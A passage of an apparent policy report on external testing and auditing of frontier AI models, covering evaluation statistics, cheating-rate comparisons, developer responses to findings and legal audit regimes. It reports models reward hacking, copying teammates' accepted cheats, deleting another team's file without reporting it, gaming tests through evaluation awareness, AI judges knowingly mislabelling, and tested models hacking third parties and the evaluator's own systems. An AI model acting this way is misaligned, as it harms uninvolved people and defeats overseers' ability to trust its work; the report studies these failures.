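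Blocking internet access stops a model from looking up answers but doesn't remove answers it learned in training. Private questions are safer, but an evaluator who runs them through a developer's servers has to send them to the developer. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that outside testing therefore has to protect the evaluator's secrets as well as the developer's. A developer can agree not to train on the questions, either by contract or verbally, as OpenAI did with FrontierMath, but outsiders can't easily check whether it complied.

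Google DeepMind is trying a technical solution, which Isaac, Messing and Lum announced in August 2026 in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. Tests would run in cryptographically secure enclaves, which are meant to bring the questions and the model together without either side seeing the other's secrets. MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI did an unpaid audit for DeepMind. It also quotes a complaint from AVERI's Carly Tryens that rules require security and privacy in audits but give little guidance on how to achieve them. An enclave would protect the questions from the developer, but it wouldn't stop a model from recognising a test, and somebody would still have to check that the hidden questions were any good.

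### Tuning to a leaderboard

A developer can also gain an advantage without seeing any test answers. On Chatbot Arena, people vote for the better of two anonymous chatbots' responses. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 study by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, found that a few developers could test many private versions of a model there and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4.

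Submitting many versions of a model and keeping only the highest score inflates the result, even if no version is better than the others. Suppose a developer submits 27 equally good versions, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest score will be about 20 points above the truth on average, purely by luck. A developer that submits one version gets no such bonus. Developers also learn from repeated tries what voters like, which may have little to do with whether an answer is correct.

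Newer public comparisons have closed part of this gap. Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. Its researchers write the tests, keep the questions private, run them on each new release and publish every result, so a developer can't quietly drop a bad score. But Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to developers, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). If a customer can practise on the same or very similar scenarios before a launch, some of the old problem returns.

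### Grading errors

A model can fail a task because the instructions were ambiguous or the testing software broke, or pass because the checker looked only at part of the answer. These errors don't necessarily cancel out. A few impossible tasks in a set make every model look weaker and can lead agents to cheat. During one of the UK institute's tests, a task that was impossible by mistake led a model to run code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own systems.

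Large tests now often rely on AI graders, which can have faults. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026) summarises research in which judges based on Claude knowingly gave the wrong label up to 86% of the time when the right one would have trained away behaviour they endorsed. That figure is the worst case in a study designed to look for the problem, so it isn't an error rate for ordinary grading. But evaluators who use one company's model to grade that company's models should be especially careful.

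The basic remedy is for evaluators to have people grade a random sample without seeing the AI grader's verdicts, then publish how often the people and the AI disagreed. Before reusing a task that every model fails, they should also have a person solve it. Both checks take expert time, and errors in private questions are harder for outsiders to find.

### The arithmetic of rare behaviour

Even a perfectly graded test can miss something rare. Suppose a model misbehaves in a fraction *p* of runs. The chance that *n* independent runs are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that fits a clean record at the usual 95% level, set this chance to 5%:

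(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the upper bound on the rate after *n* clean runs is about 3/*n*. After 300 clean runs, the true rate could still be 1%. At that rate, a model that customers used a million times a day would misbehave about 10,000 times a day.

The same formula gives the number of runs needed to catch a rare fault. An evaluator needs about 30,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 runs. Those runs would cost about $55,000 for one model at the average price the Princeton team paid per agent attempt. If the monitor catches only 80% of cases, the evaluator needs 37,500 runs.

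These figures assume that runs are independent, which they rarely are. An evaluator might get 300 runs by trying 30 tasks ten times each. If the model always does the same thing on a given task, the repeats add nothing, and the upper bound is about 10% instead of 1%. If the repeats are only partly correlated, statisticians divide the number of runs by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of repeats per task and ρ is the correlation between them. With ten repeats and a correlation of 0.5, the 300 runs count as about 55 independent runs, and the bound is roughly 5.5%. An evaluator who sees no failures can't estimate the correlation from those runs, because they all had the same result.

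The assumption fails more badly when agents can see one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When those agents moved to a new problem with an empty record, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of agents that had earlier seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Three hundred clean runs by isolated agents would therefore be weak evidence of how 300 agents would behave if they shared a message board, as OpenAI's agents did before the attack on Hugging Face.

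Test runs also differ from real use. Customers give agents longer jobs, messier instructions and more tools than most tests do. *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?* (Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), a summary of a workshop held by Brookings and Carnegie Mellon University, concludes that many existing methods suit agents badly because agents act over time and pursue open-ended goals. The average rate is even less relevant to attacks, because an attacker looks for one input that works and then uses it repeatedly.

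Evaluators can get more from a limited number of runs by using many different tasks instead of many repeats, and by concentrating on situations that seem likely to provoke the behaviour. This makes them much better at finding a fault, but the rate at which the fault appears in their tests is no longer an estimate of how often customers will see it.

### Turning access into evidence

The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) is a fair warning about the access that developers promised in September. All of these faults remain when an evaluator works inside the developer's office. An observation supports a claim only if it would probably have come out differently had the claim been false. Suppose an embedded evaluator reads 1,000 transcripts and finds no sabotage. If she would have missed well-hidden sabotage, she has learned little about whether the model is hiding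 any.

Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, suggests treating evaluations like any other experiment and asking what the researchers measured and which claims that supports. In her example, a paper reports that a treatment suppresses the production of a protein because treated cells contain less of it. But the cells might instead be breaking the protein down faster. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* proposes much the same check for policymakers, starting with exactly what someone is claiming about the system. For the virology test, a claim that the model would help a novice do the laboratory work needs a separate experiment with people.

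Repeatable methods let a second team check whether a result depended on the first team's choices. Efroni released all the test environments and transcripts for the planted hacks. METR has released Hawk, its software for running large evaluations, and at least one government unit uses it. Vaid registered the experiments in advance, which makes it harder to pick the most striking comparison afterwards. *Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem* proposes that outside organisations run every evaluation in a system card by a standard method, so that a company in a hurry can't decide how many trials are enough.

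A reporting standard costs less and would catch many of the problems already described. For each result, a reader needs to know:

- the exact version of the model, its safeguards, and the tools and computing budget it had
- how many tasks and runs the evaluators planned, completed and threw out
- how they detected and counted cheating
- who or what graded the answers, and how often a second grader disagreed
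- the uncertainty in the result, allowing for repeated runs of the same task

When evaluators use standard methods, developers can train for the familiar tests, and a faithful rerun repeats any mistake in the original. Evaluators probably need a stable set of tests for comparing models and a changing, less predictable set for finding new problems.

### Gray Swan's comparison of cheating rates

Outside testing can still produce results that no developer's own team would. Gray Swan gave 20 models the same 25 scenarios and measured how often each model cheated on ordinary work. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was using and didn't report it. Faisal writes that the scenarios covered 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times.

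| Model or group | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Google's Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The differences between the best and worst models are far too large to be due to chance. A company can use them to choose a model to work unsupervised, and embarrassment gives the makers of the worst models a reason to bring their numbers down.

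Differences between neighbouring models in the ranking mean much less. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its rank against a model a few points away is weak evidence of a real difference. The ranking also applies only to cheating. Google's newest models, for example, were among the strongest at resisting hidden instructions planted by attackers.

The low rates at the top are harder to interpret. Five months after METR found so much cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan recorded a rate of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The newer model may be much better behaved, Gray Swan's scenarios may give it less reason to cheat than METR's long tasks did, or the model may be better at recognising a test. METR's earlier warning about models that learn to avoid detection applies here, and behaviour in 25 scenarios can't show which explanation is right.

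Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. But it sells services to developers and is working on 12 more benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models appear in the tracker. It publishes the data for each model and environment for free, which gives some protection because critics can look for results that seem too favorable.

### When the test does the harm

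In the worst measurement failure of 2026, models being tested attacked people who had nothing to do with the tests. Besides the attack on Hugging Face and the break-ins linked to Irregular's test environment, incidents occurred in the UK institute's own tests. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that models from Anthropic and OpenAI had attacked real people and organisations. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, Claude Mythos 5 used fake online identities and deceptive messages to target real software developers in a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people rely on. Girard's *Agents* also lists a Meta model that hacked a third party.

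Claude models broke into real companies partly because they mistook them for simulations. Testers usually worry that evaluation awareness will make a model behave too well, but a model that believes its targets are fictional may also be more reckless than it would be in ordinary use. That belief is understandable when the instructions describe an exercise, so the tester has to make sure the exercise is sealed off.

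Some of the incidents may share a cause. Onyx Digital Intelligence's *The evaluations were never sealed* (2026), an anonymous blog post, counted seven disclosed incidents by early August and connected five of them, at three developers, to the contractor Irregular. The post is a weak source, but if its count is roughly right, a single mistake by one contractor spoiled tests for several companies, which is a risk of having so few specialist firms.

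Afterwards, evaluators reviewed their own records. METR reported in August that an initial scan had found no evidence of its agents hacking third parties, and promised a more detailed update. The UK institute tightened its security after the model tried to get into its systems, which set off an alert. The institute said the attempt caused no damage but could have succeeded against less secure infrastructure. Anthropic planned to bring in METR to review its incidents, according to *Anthropic Has Some Alignment Problems*.

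Searching old transcripts can find attacks only after they have happened. Before a hacking test starts, evaluators can try to reach the internet from inside the test environment and check that no fictional target shares a name with a real one. They also need a monitor that can stop a run in progress. Cutting off the internet makes some tests less realistic and may lower the score of an agent that normally searches the web, but this is a reasonable tradeoff for models that can break into a company by mistake.

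## Whether companies act on the findings

A sound test makes a model safer only if someone acts on the result. Stephen Casper, who led the 2024 paper on the limits of black-box audits, and three co-authors tried to count how often that happens. Harvard's Belfer Center published their study, *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, in November 2026. For 86% of the serious findings they examined, they found no public record of the company fixing the problem and citing the finding as the reason.

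### How the study counted

The researchers collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026, and extracted 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. Many findings give a company nothing to fix, such as a score showing that one model codes better than another. The researchers kept 211 adverse test results that concerned an identifiable model or developer and might show a credible safety hazard. They used the developers' own public safety frameworks to judge what counted as a hazard, which makes the results harder for those companies to dismiss.

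Of the 211 findings, 179 also met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk. For each of these, the researchers looked for a specific mitigation, such as a changed model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The mitigation had to be proportionate to the finding, and the company had to have documented it publicly and said what prompted it.

If a university team reports that a chatbot gives expert help with a dangerous virus, and the company announces a new filter and says it is responding to the report, that counts as a response. Adding the same filter without explanation does not count, nor does thanking the team and promising to look into it. Of the 179 findings, 25 had a response that counted and 154 (86.0%) did not.

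Governments were not much more likely to act on the findings. The Belfer Center study documents some policy uptake for 40 of the 211 findings, or 19%, but binding action in only one case. Without binding requirements, the developer decides how to respond. For instance, Anthropic could refuse when a British parliamentary committee asked to see METR's full November assessment.

The sample includes government institutes, so the 86% does not describe METR, Apollo Research and their peers alone. The figure could differ widely between types of evaluator. An institute that tests a model before release may be able to talk to the developer's engineers when they can still change the model, while an academic who tests a released model may have no contact with the company.

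### Fixes that leave no record

The researchers found limited public evidence that developers consistently respond in ways outsiders can attribute and verify. People will probably repeat this as "companies ignore 86% of serious findings", which is a broader claim than the researchers made.

A company can have good reasons to fix a fault quietly. Describing the fix may help attackers get around it, and crediting an outsider means admitting that the company's own tests missed the fault. Brundage and colleagues found that companies often update their systems without giving outsiders access to reassess the risk. An update could therefore remove a reported fault, or bring it back, without the evaluator knowing.

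OpenAI's recent models show how hard it is to trace the cause of an unannounced fix. If GPT-6.2 Astra does cheat less than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI may have made the improvement because of METR's finding, the attack on Hugging Face, or cheating its own staff had already noticed. Outside tests would give the same results in each case.

Unannounced fixes could substantially change the study's results. If developers fixed 65 of the 154 findings (42%) without saying so, they acted on a majority of the 179. Nobody outside the companies knows whether the actual number is closer to 5 or to 100.

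Some findings may not have needed a response. The company might already have had an adequate safeguard or been about to retire the model. A finding that a model is good at hacking might only confirm that the existing restrictions are needed. Companies also had at most about three months to respond to findings from August 2026 before the study appeared. But this objection is weaker than the first. Even if half of the 154 findings needed no response, the response rate among the rest would rise only from 14% to about 25%.

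The coding also involves judgement, for example about whether a filter that stops most of the reported attacks is a proportionate or inadequate response. Reasonable people would disagree about some cases, but they would have to reverse about 65 decisions in the companies' favour to bring the 86% below 50%.

A count of published findings also leaves out how companies respond to private ones. For its Frontier Risk Report, METR wrote a private report for each of the four companies. The count could not include whether a company fixed something because of its private report or read it and did nothing.

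*Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies disclose AI risks, has a similar weakness. It also relied on public documents, and says it has probably underestimated what the companies do about those risks. Its researchers invited the 178 companies for which they had contact details to correct the record. The sample leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, so the study does not show how those two respond to evaluators. It also notes that a company that acknowledges a risk has not necessarily dealt with it. Similarly, some of the 25 documented responses in the Belfer Center's count may not have worked.

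### Changes that outsiders can trace

OpenAI left one of the clearest records when it published its responses to the outside reviewers of its gpt-oss experiments. METR, one of the reviewers, published its own account of its recommendations and OpenAI's follow-up in October 2025, so readers can compare the two accounts. The changes, though, were to the procedure for measuring the danger. The study's examples of a response are all changes to a model, its safeguards or who can use it, so a better experiment might not count as a response.

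The new classifier for Claude Fable 5 fits the definition better. Anthropic's announcement links it to the technique that Amazon's researchers reported, and a government body tested the safeguards before and after. The public record has few, if any, more complete examples of a finding leading to a fix. But the case is a poor guide to what an ordinary evaluator can expect, because the US government had by then forced the model off the market.

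A METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic in early 2026 and found weaknesses in its monitoring, some of which Anthropic had patched by August. The public version of that month's risk report sensibly left out details of the monitoring's known weaknesses, because a model might learn them from its training data. Readers therefore can't judge how much of the problem remains.

Anthropic's risk reports, which argue that a model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, have changed too. Anthropic says METR worked with it on several reviews of these reports in the year to October 2026. The first was a pilot in 2025, and METR (2025) writes that the process led to several revisions of both Anthropic's report and METR's review. METR also found the redactions in the public version justified on balance.

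METR reviewed two versions of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, dated 11 February and 3 March 2026. METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible. It objected that evaluation awareness might have weakened the alignment tests, and pointed to some minor misbehaviour that those tests had missed. METR expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the March version in substance.

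These reviews came too late to affect the decision to release the model. Anthropic had planned from the start to publish the sabotage report shortly after the launch on 5 February. METR's review appeared five weeks later, and METR said its confidence in its conclusion rested partly on the model having been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

### The survey of 16 employees

METR's next review shows which kinds of findings a company accepts easily. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The model had already reached the top of most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

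At first, five of the 16 participants gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted those five and afterwards reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. It mentioned the five in the model's system card, but told only METR, in private correspondence, that one of them had never directly answered the question. Anthropic said this person had clearly been answering a different question.

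METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) called the published sentence inaccurate and suggested replacing it with a statement that one participant did not directly answer and the other fifteen put the chance below 50% after the follow-up. Because METR expected Anthropic to make the correction, it removed that objection and a minor one from the updated review.

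Four other objections that METR rated as significant stayed in:

- The lowest answer on offer was "unlikely", meaning anything under 50%, so a respondent who thought the chance was 45% looked the same as one who thought it was zero.
- METR's earlier research had made it doubt that people can accurately judge how AI affects their own work.
- Anthropic treated AI research as an early warning for other dangerous fields, such as biology, without arguing explicitly that it would be automated first.
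- AI could speed up research dramatically, and dangerously, long before it could do all of the work alone.

The expected correction would take one sentence, but answering the other objections would require a new survey, more evidence or a different argument. Even the changes METR anticipated would not have resolved its main criticism, that the evidence was inadequate. Anthropic could have blocked publication under the agreement for this review, so it deserves credit for letting readers see a criticism it had not resolved.

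The review was also losing practical importance by the time METR published it on 8 May. METR had spent about nine weeks on one section of one report, and its conclusions did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model. A company that releases models this quickly can leave an objection unanswered until the model it concerns is outdated.

METR had also recommended that Anthropic report better leading indicators of AI progress. Anthropic's August report estimated how much AI was speeding up its research, and the private version gave figures. METR's recommendation could have prompted the estimate, but Anthropic was already monitoring the pace of its model improvements in February and might have published one anyway. Under strict coding, this would count as no attributed response.

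When METR published its updated review, Anthropic had not yet made the changes METR assumed. METR promised a further review only if the public report differed in a way that affected METR's opinions. To find out what Anthropic finally changed, readers have to compare the two versions of Anthropic's report. A short public note listing each objection and its outcome would save them that work.

### What other industries do differently

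The last part of the Belfer Center study compares the accountability of AI evaluators with that of oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. The researchers conclude that formal mechanisms for access, response, remediation, verification and follow-up, modelled on those sectors, could make developers respond to findings more consistently.

Frontier AI has informal versions of all five, and most of them depend on the developer's goodwill. On access, for example, Charnock and colleagues quote Anthropic's policy as providing for tests by outsiders "as appropriate", and OpenAI's as promising to work with them "when available and feasible". The company decides when those conditions hold. It can also choose not to reply to a finding, or reply without changing anything.

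The UK's AI Security Institute, one of the best-equipped testers, could not properly test whether the final configuration of GPT-5.5's safeguards worked, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). The article complains that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe, and that companies are not obliged to listen to their evaluators.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes how a stricter procedure might work for AI. After an adverse finding, the company would document what it did and why, and send this to the verifier and the body that oversees verifiers. The verifier would then retest the system in the settings where people use it and check that the fix had not broken something else. The company and the oversight body would receive the full record. A business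 that uses the model would learn how the model performs in that business's setting, without seeing the developer's trade secrets.

This would largely solve the problem of silent fixes. A developer could keep the details of a safeguard secret, but the oversight body would know whether the safeguard existed and whether an independent test had confirmed that it worked. A later study could then count fixes from the oversight body's records instead of searching company announcements.

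The comparison with other industries is limited because a drug regulator can keep a product off the market and METR can't. Evaluators could still adopt some of the procedure without any new law, by numbering their findings, asking for a reply by a certain date, publishing the reply or noting that none came, and repeating the failed test on the next model. Retesting would be the hardest part for a small nonprofit, since it needs staff time and, for an unreleased model, the developer's permission. The study's comparison also can't show how well these steps would work for AI, where a fault may appear once in a hundred runs and the developer may have replaced the model before anyone finishes retesting it.

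## Audits required by law and the record of audits in other fields

The law requires little of that procedure from AI developers. As of December 2026, no American law in force requires a frontier developer to have an outside evaluator test its models. Illinois will require annual audits of large developers from 2028, and the European Union asks for outside tests in a voluntary code.

### The EU's code and the Commission's new powers

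The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them for serious risks, but lets them use their own staff. Only the Code of Practice requires outside evaluators, and the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the code as a voluntary tool for complying with the Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still comply with the Act, but it can try to demonstrate compliance without using outside evaluators.

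Appendix 3.5 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) requires signatories to have qualified independent external evaluators test a new model before release, in addition to testing it themselves. The evaluators must have expertise in the risk, experience testing models and adequate security, and they must agree to protect commercial secrets. The developer must give them the kinds of access, information, time and computing resources that the Code prescribes for internal teams. The developer can't store or analyse the evaluators' test questions, or the model's answers, without their permission.

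The Code defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. A strict reading would exclude much of the field. METR takes no money from developers but uses free tokens they provide, and Anthropic pays Accenture. The Code sets no threshold, so the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these developers, will have to decide what counts as dependence.

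A developer can skip outside evaluation if a new model is at least as safe as an earlier one. To qualify, the new model must score no more than negligibly higher than the earlier one on up-to-date benchmarks, and the developer must have no reason to expect a materially greater risk. This suits minor updates, but the developer makes the judgement and justifies it to the AI Office afterwards. Also, if both models get nearly full marks on a benchmark, the scores wouldn't show that the new one is more capable.

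The Code also excuses a developer that searches early for a qualified evaluator and can't appoint one. Its example of an adequate search is a public call that stays open for 20 business days. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The European think tank interface had recommended a very similar exemption because the market for evaluators was so young. It also wanted the AI Office to accredit evaluators, but the Code doesn't include an accreditation scheme.

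This exemption could matter a lot while qualified teams are scarce. In their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting assumed that about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet these obligations. A handful of specialist teams can't spend four weeks on every model that 15 companies release.

After a release, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its chain of thought, and the version with the fewest safeguards. They can't retaliate against these evaluators for testing within the rules or publishing what they find, and normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. This is a stronger safe harbor than most companies offer on their own. Anthropic's bounty policy, for example, sets no such deadline. But each developer writes the criteria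 for choosing evaluators, and the promise doesn't clearly protect anyone the developer hasn't chosen.

A signatory also has to tell the AI Office whether and how outside evaluations influenced its decision to release a model, and attach any available reports. The AI Office could use these records to trace fixes that companies never announce. The public won't see most of the records, because the Code requires companies to publish at most a summary.

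Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act against developers of general-purpose AI models. Under Article 92 of the Act, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate a model if it lacks the information to judge the developer's compliance, or if it wants to investigate a serious risk across the EU. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, so the developer doesn't choose who evaluates its model.

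The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission demand a model's weights, its source code, the ability to inspect and change the model's state as it runs, and every level of access that the developer's employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would record the tests. It must consider an expert's contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months when judging whether the expert is independent. The developer can object to an expert but has no veto.

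On paper this goes well beyond what METR or Apollo Research has negotiated. But it lets the Commission investigate without requiring anyone to examine each new model. The Commission may also struggle to find experts, since many qualified people have had a contract with a developer in the past year.

Under *Article 93*, if an evaluation raises serious concerns, the European Commission can request new safeguards and can also have the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. In urgent cases, it can block a release before opening formal proceedings.

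### Disclosing outside tests and requiring them

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Illinois's SB 315 has much the same definitions, thresholds and structure as both, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). These laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and place their heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

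All three states require large developers to disclose their use of outside testing, but not to commission any. A developer's framework must describe its approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and with each new model the developer must publish a report summarising how far third-party evaluators were involved. A company whose framework promised no outside tests could comply by truthfully reporting that there were none. If the framework does promise them, the company must arrange them, but a promise to do so "as appropriate", the wording in Anthropic's policy, is hard to break.

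| | Outside tests of models | Independent audit of the company | Start | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code and AI Act | Required of the Code's signatories, with exemptions | Not required | Code published July 2025, enforcement of the Act from August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Disclosure only | Not required | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
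| New York RAISE Act | Disclosure only | Not required | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois SB 315 | Disclosure only | Required every year | Some duties from January 2027, framework and audit from January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required an annual independent audit, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

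### The Illinois audit

Illinois became the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law, formally the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the rules on frameworks and public reports. The audit and framework duties both start on 1 January 2028, but the Act sets no deadline for finishing the first audit, so the public may not see a report until late 2028 or even 2029.

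The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither can have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But the Act doesn't define "financial interest", ban the auditor from selling the developer other services, or require the developer to change auditors after a set number of years. It is unclear, for example, whether Accenture could audit Anthropic while earning money by helping other companies adopt Claude.

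The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the job, including the unredacted versions of documents the developer has published. The developer can make her read the material on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. Her signed report has to cover:

- whether the company has substantially complied, with an explanation of any material deviations
- the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority
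- her methods and the information she reviewed
- everyone who worked on the audit, and any conflicts of interest

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and describe what kind of material it removed and why. The state gets the redacted copy too. The attorney general can ask for access to the report, but the Act lets the company make the same redactions. The attorney general, who is the only official who can sue the company, may therefore know less about its failings than the auditor does.

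A developer can be fined for skipping the audit or breaking its own framework. The maximum first penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, and it is trivial for the largest developers. Bad publicity is probably a stronger deterrent, which is another reason to worry about the redactions.

A developer can also comply by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that Illinois recognises as equivalent. It would have to require independent audits at least as strict as the state's, so the voluntary White House accord seems unlikely to qualify.

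Congress has not passed such a law. By 4 December 2026, its members had put forward three major proposals, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The three are Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. The MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies.

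### Keeping a promise and making a good one

Suppose a developer's framework promises that its staff will spend one day testing whether each new model can help with biological weapons. An auditor checks the records, finds that they spent the day, and reports that the company complied. She hasn't considered whether one day is enough. To judge that, she would need an expert in biological weapons and some idea of what a careful company would do.

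Illinois mostly asks for the first kind of audit. The law firm Akerman says the purpose is to check whether developers follow their own stated protocols, which neither California nor New York has a clear way to verify. Such audits are useful, but they give companies a reason to promise less, since a modest or vague framework is easier to follow.

The section of the Act that an auditor must check compliance with also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The auditor could therefore reasonably decide to check whether the company's claims about its models are true. But the ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and a cautious auditor may prefer to review only the paperwork.

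When METR reviewed Anthropic's staff survey, it caught an inaccurate sentence, as a good compliance auditor might have, but it mainly objected that the survey was not adequate evidence.

An auditor who judges adequacy needs a standard to judge against. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds no stable scientific consensus on how to manage the risks of frontier AI, and notes that most AI risk standards were written for narrow systems, which do one kind of task. Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but these mainly govern how an auditor gathers evidence and don't specify how much biological testing is enough.

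Brundage and colleagues want auditors to verify companies' claims and to judge their practices against regulations and industry best practice. They warn that auditing could otherwise become a "checkbox exercise". Starting with compliance still seems sensible, because auditors can already check it. The danger is that a company will advertise a clean compliance audit as proof that its models are safe.

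### Hiring software in New York City

New York City has enforced an audit requirement for hiring software since July 2023. Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must have had an independent auditor test the tool for bias within the past year, and must publish a summary of the results. The employer or the software's vendor chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor can't have helped build or use the tool, and can't have a financial interest in either company.

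The audit standard in Local Law 144 is a calculation of "impact ratios" by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. If a tool selects 50% of male applicants and 30% of female applicants, the women's impact ratio is 0.6. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very low one and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

Very few employers published anything. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give applicants. An outsider can't tell whether an employer with no published report is exempt or in breach, because the law covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do.

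New York City did little to check whether companies complied with Local Law 144. *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), a review by the New York State Comptroller, found that the responsible department had received only two complaints in about two years. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools, three-quarters of the calls never reached the right department. The department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The city also doesn't license the bias auditors or routinely check their calculations.

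Illinois has avoided some of these mistakes. Its thresholds for computing power and revenue leave a company less room to decide that the law doesn't apply to it. Starting in January 2027, large developers must file a disclosure statement, and the state will publish a list of those that have filed, so anybody can notice a missing audit report. The state will still need staff who can tell a good audit from a bad one.

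### Large platforms under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has been much more successful at getting audits done. It requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to have an independent audit every year. Companies including Google, Meta and TikTok published their first audit reports in late 2024.

The platform chooses and pays the auditor here too, but under stricter rules than in Illinois. An auditor can't sell the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit or the 12 months after it. An auditor also can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. The large accounting firms did most of the early work. They have long experience of testing companies' internal controls but much less of studying recommendation algorithms.

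The auditor has to judge the platform against the DSA itself. Some of the law's duties are precise, such as keeping a public database of advertisements, but others are vague, such as taking "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against risks to elections or public health. For the vague duties, the auditor has to judge whether the platform's measures are adequate. But in the first round, auditors often used definitions and benchmarks the platform had supplied, then checked whether it had a process and followed it. An AI auditor with no agreed safety standard would be tempted to do the same.

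Some auditors also declined to reach conclusions about duties that the Commission was already investigating. They understandably didn't want to contradict a regulator a few months later, but this left gaps on some of the most disputed questions. The overall opinions are not much help either, because one negative conclusion makes the whole opinion negative. A platform with a single failing can therefore get the same result as one with many.

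The most useful part of the system is the response it requires from platforms. A platform that gets anything less than a fully positive opinion has a month to explain how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations, or why it won't, and must publish this response along with the audit. SB 315 requires the auditor to recommend improvements but doesn't require the developer to respond to them.

No dedicated regulator licenses DSA auditors or inspects their work. The Commission reads the audit reports, which may help it decide where to look, but it can also investigate a platform without waiting for an audit. It opened a case against X in December 2023, almost a year before the first audits came out, and fined the company €120 million in December 2025.

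### Company accounts before and after 2002

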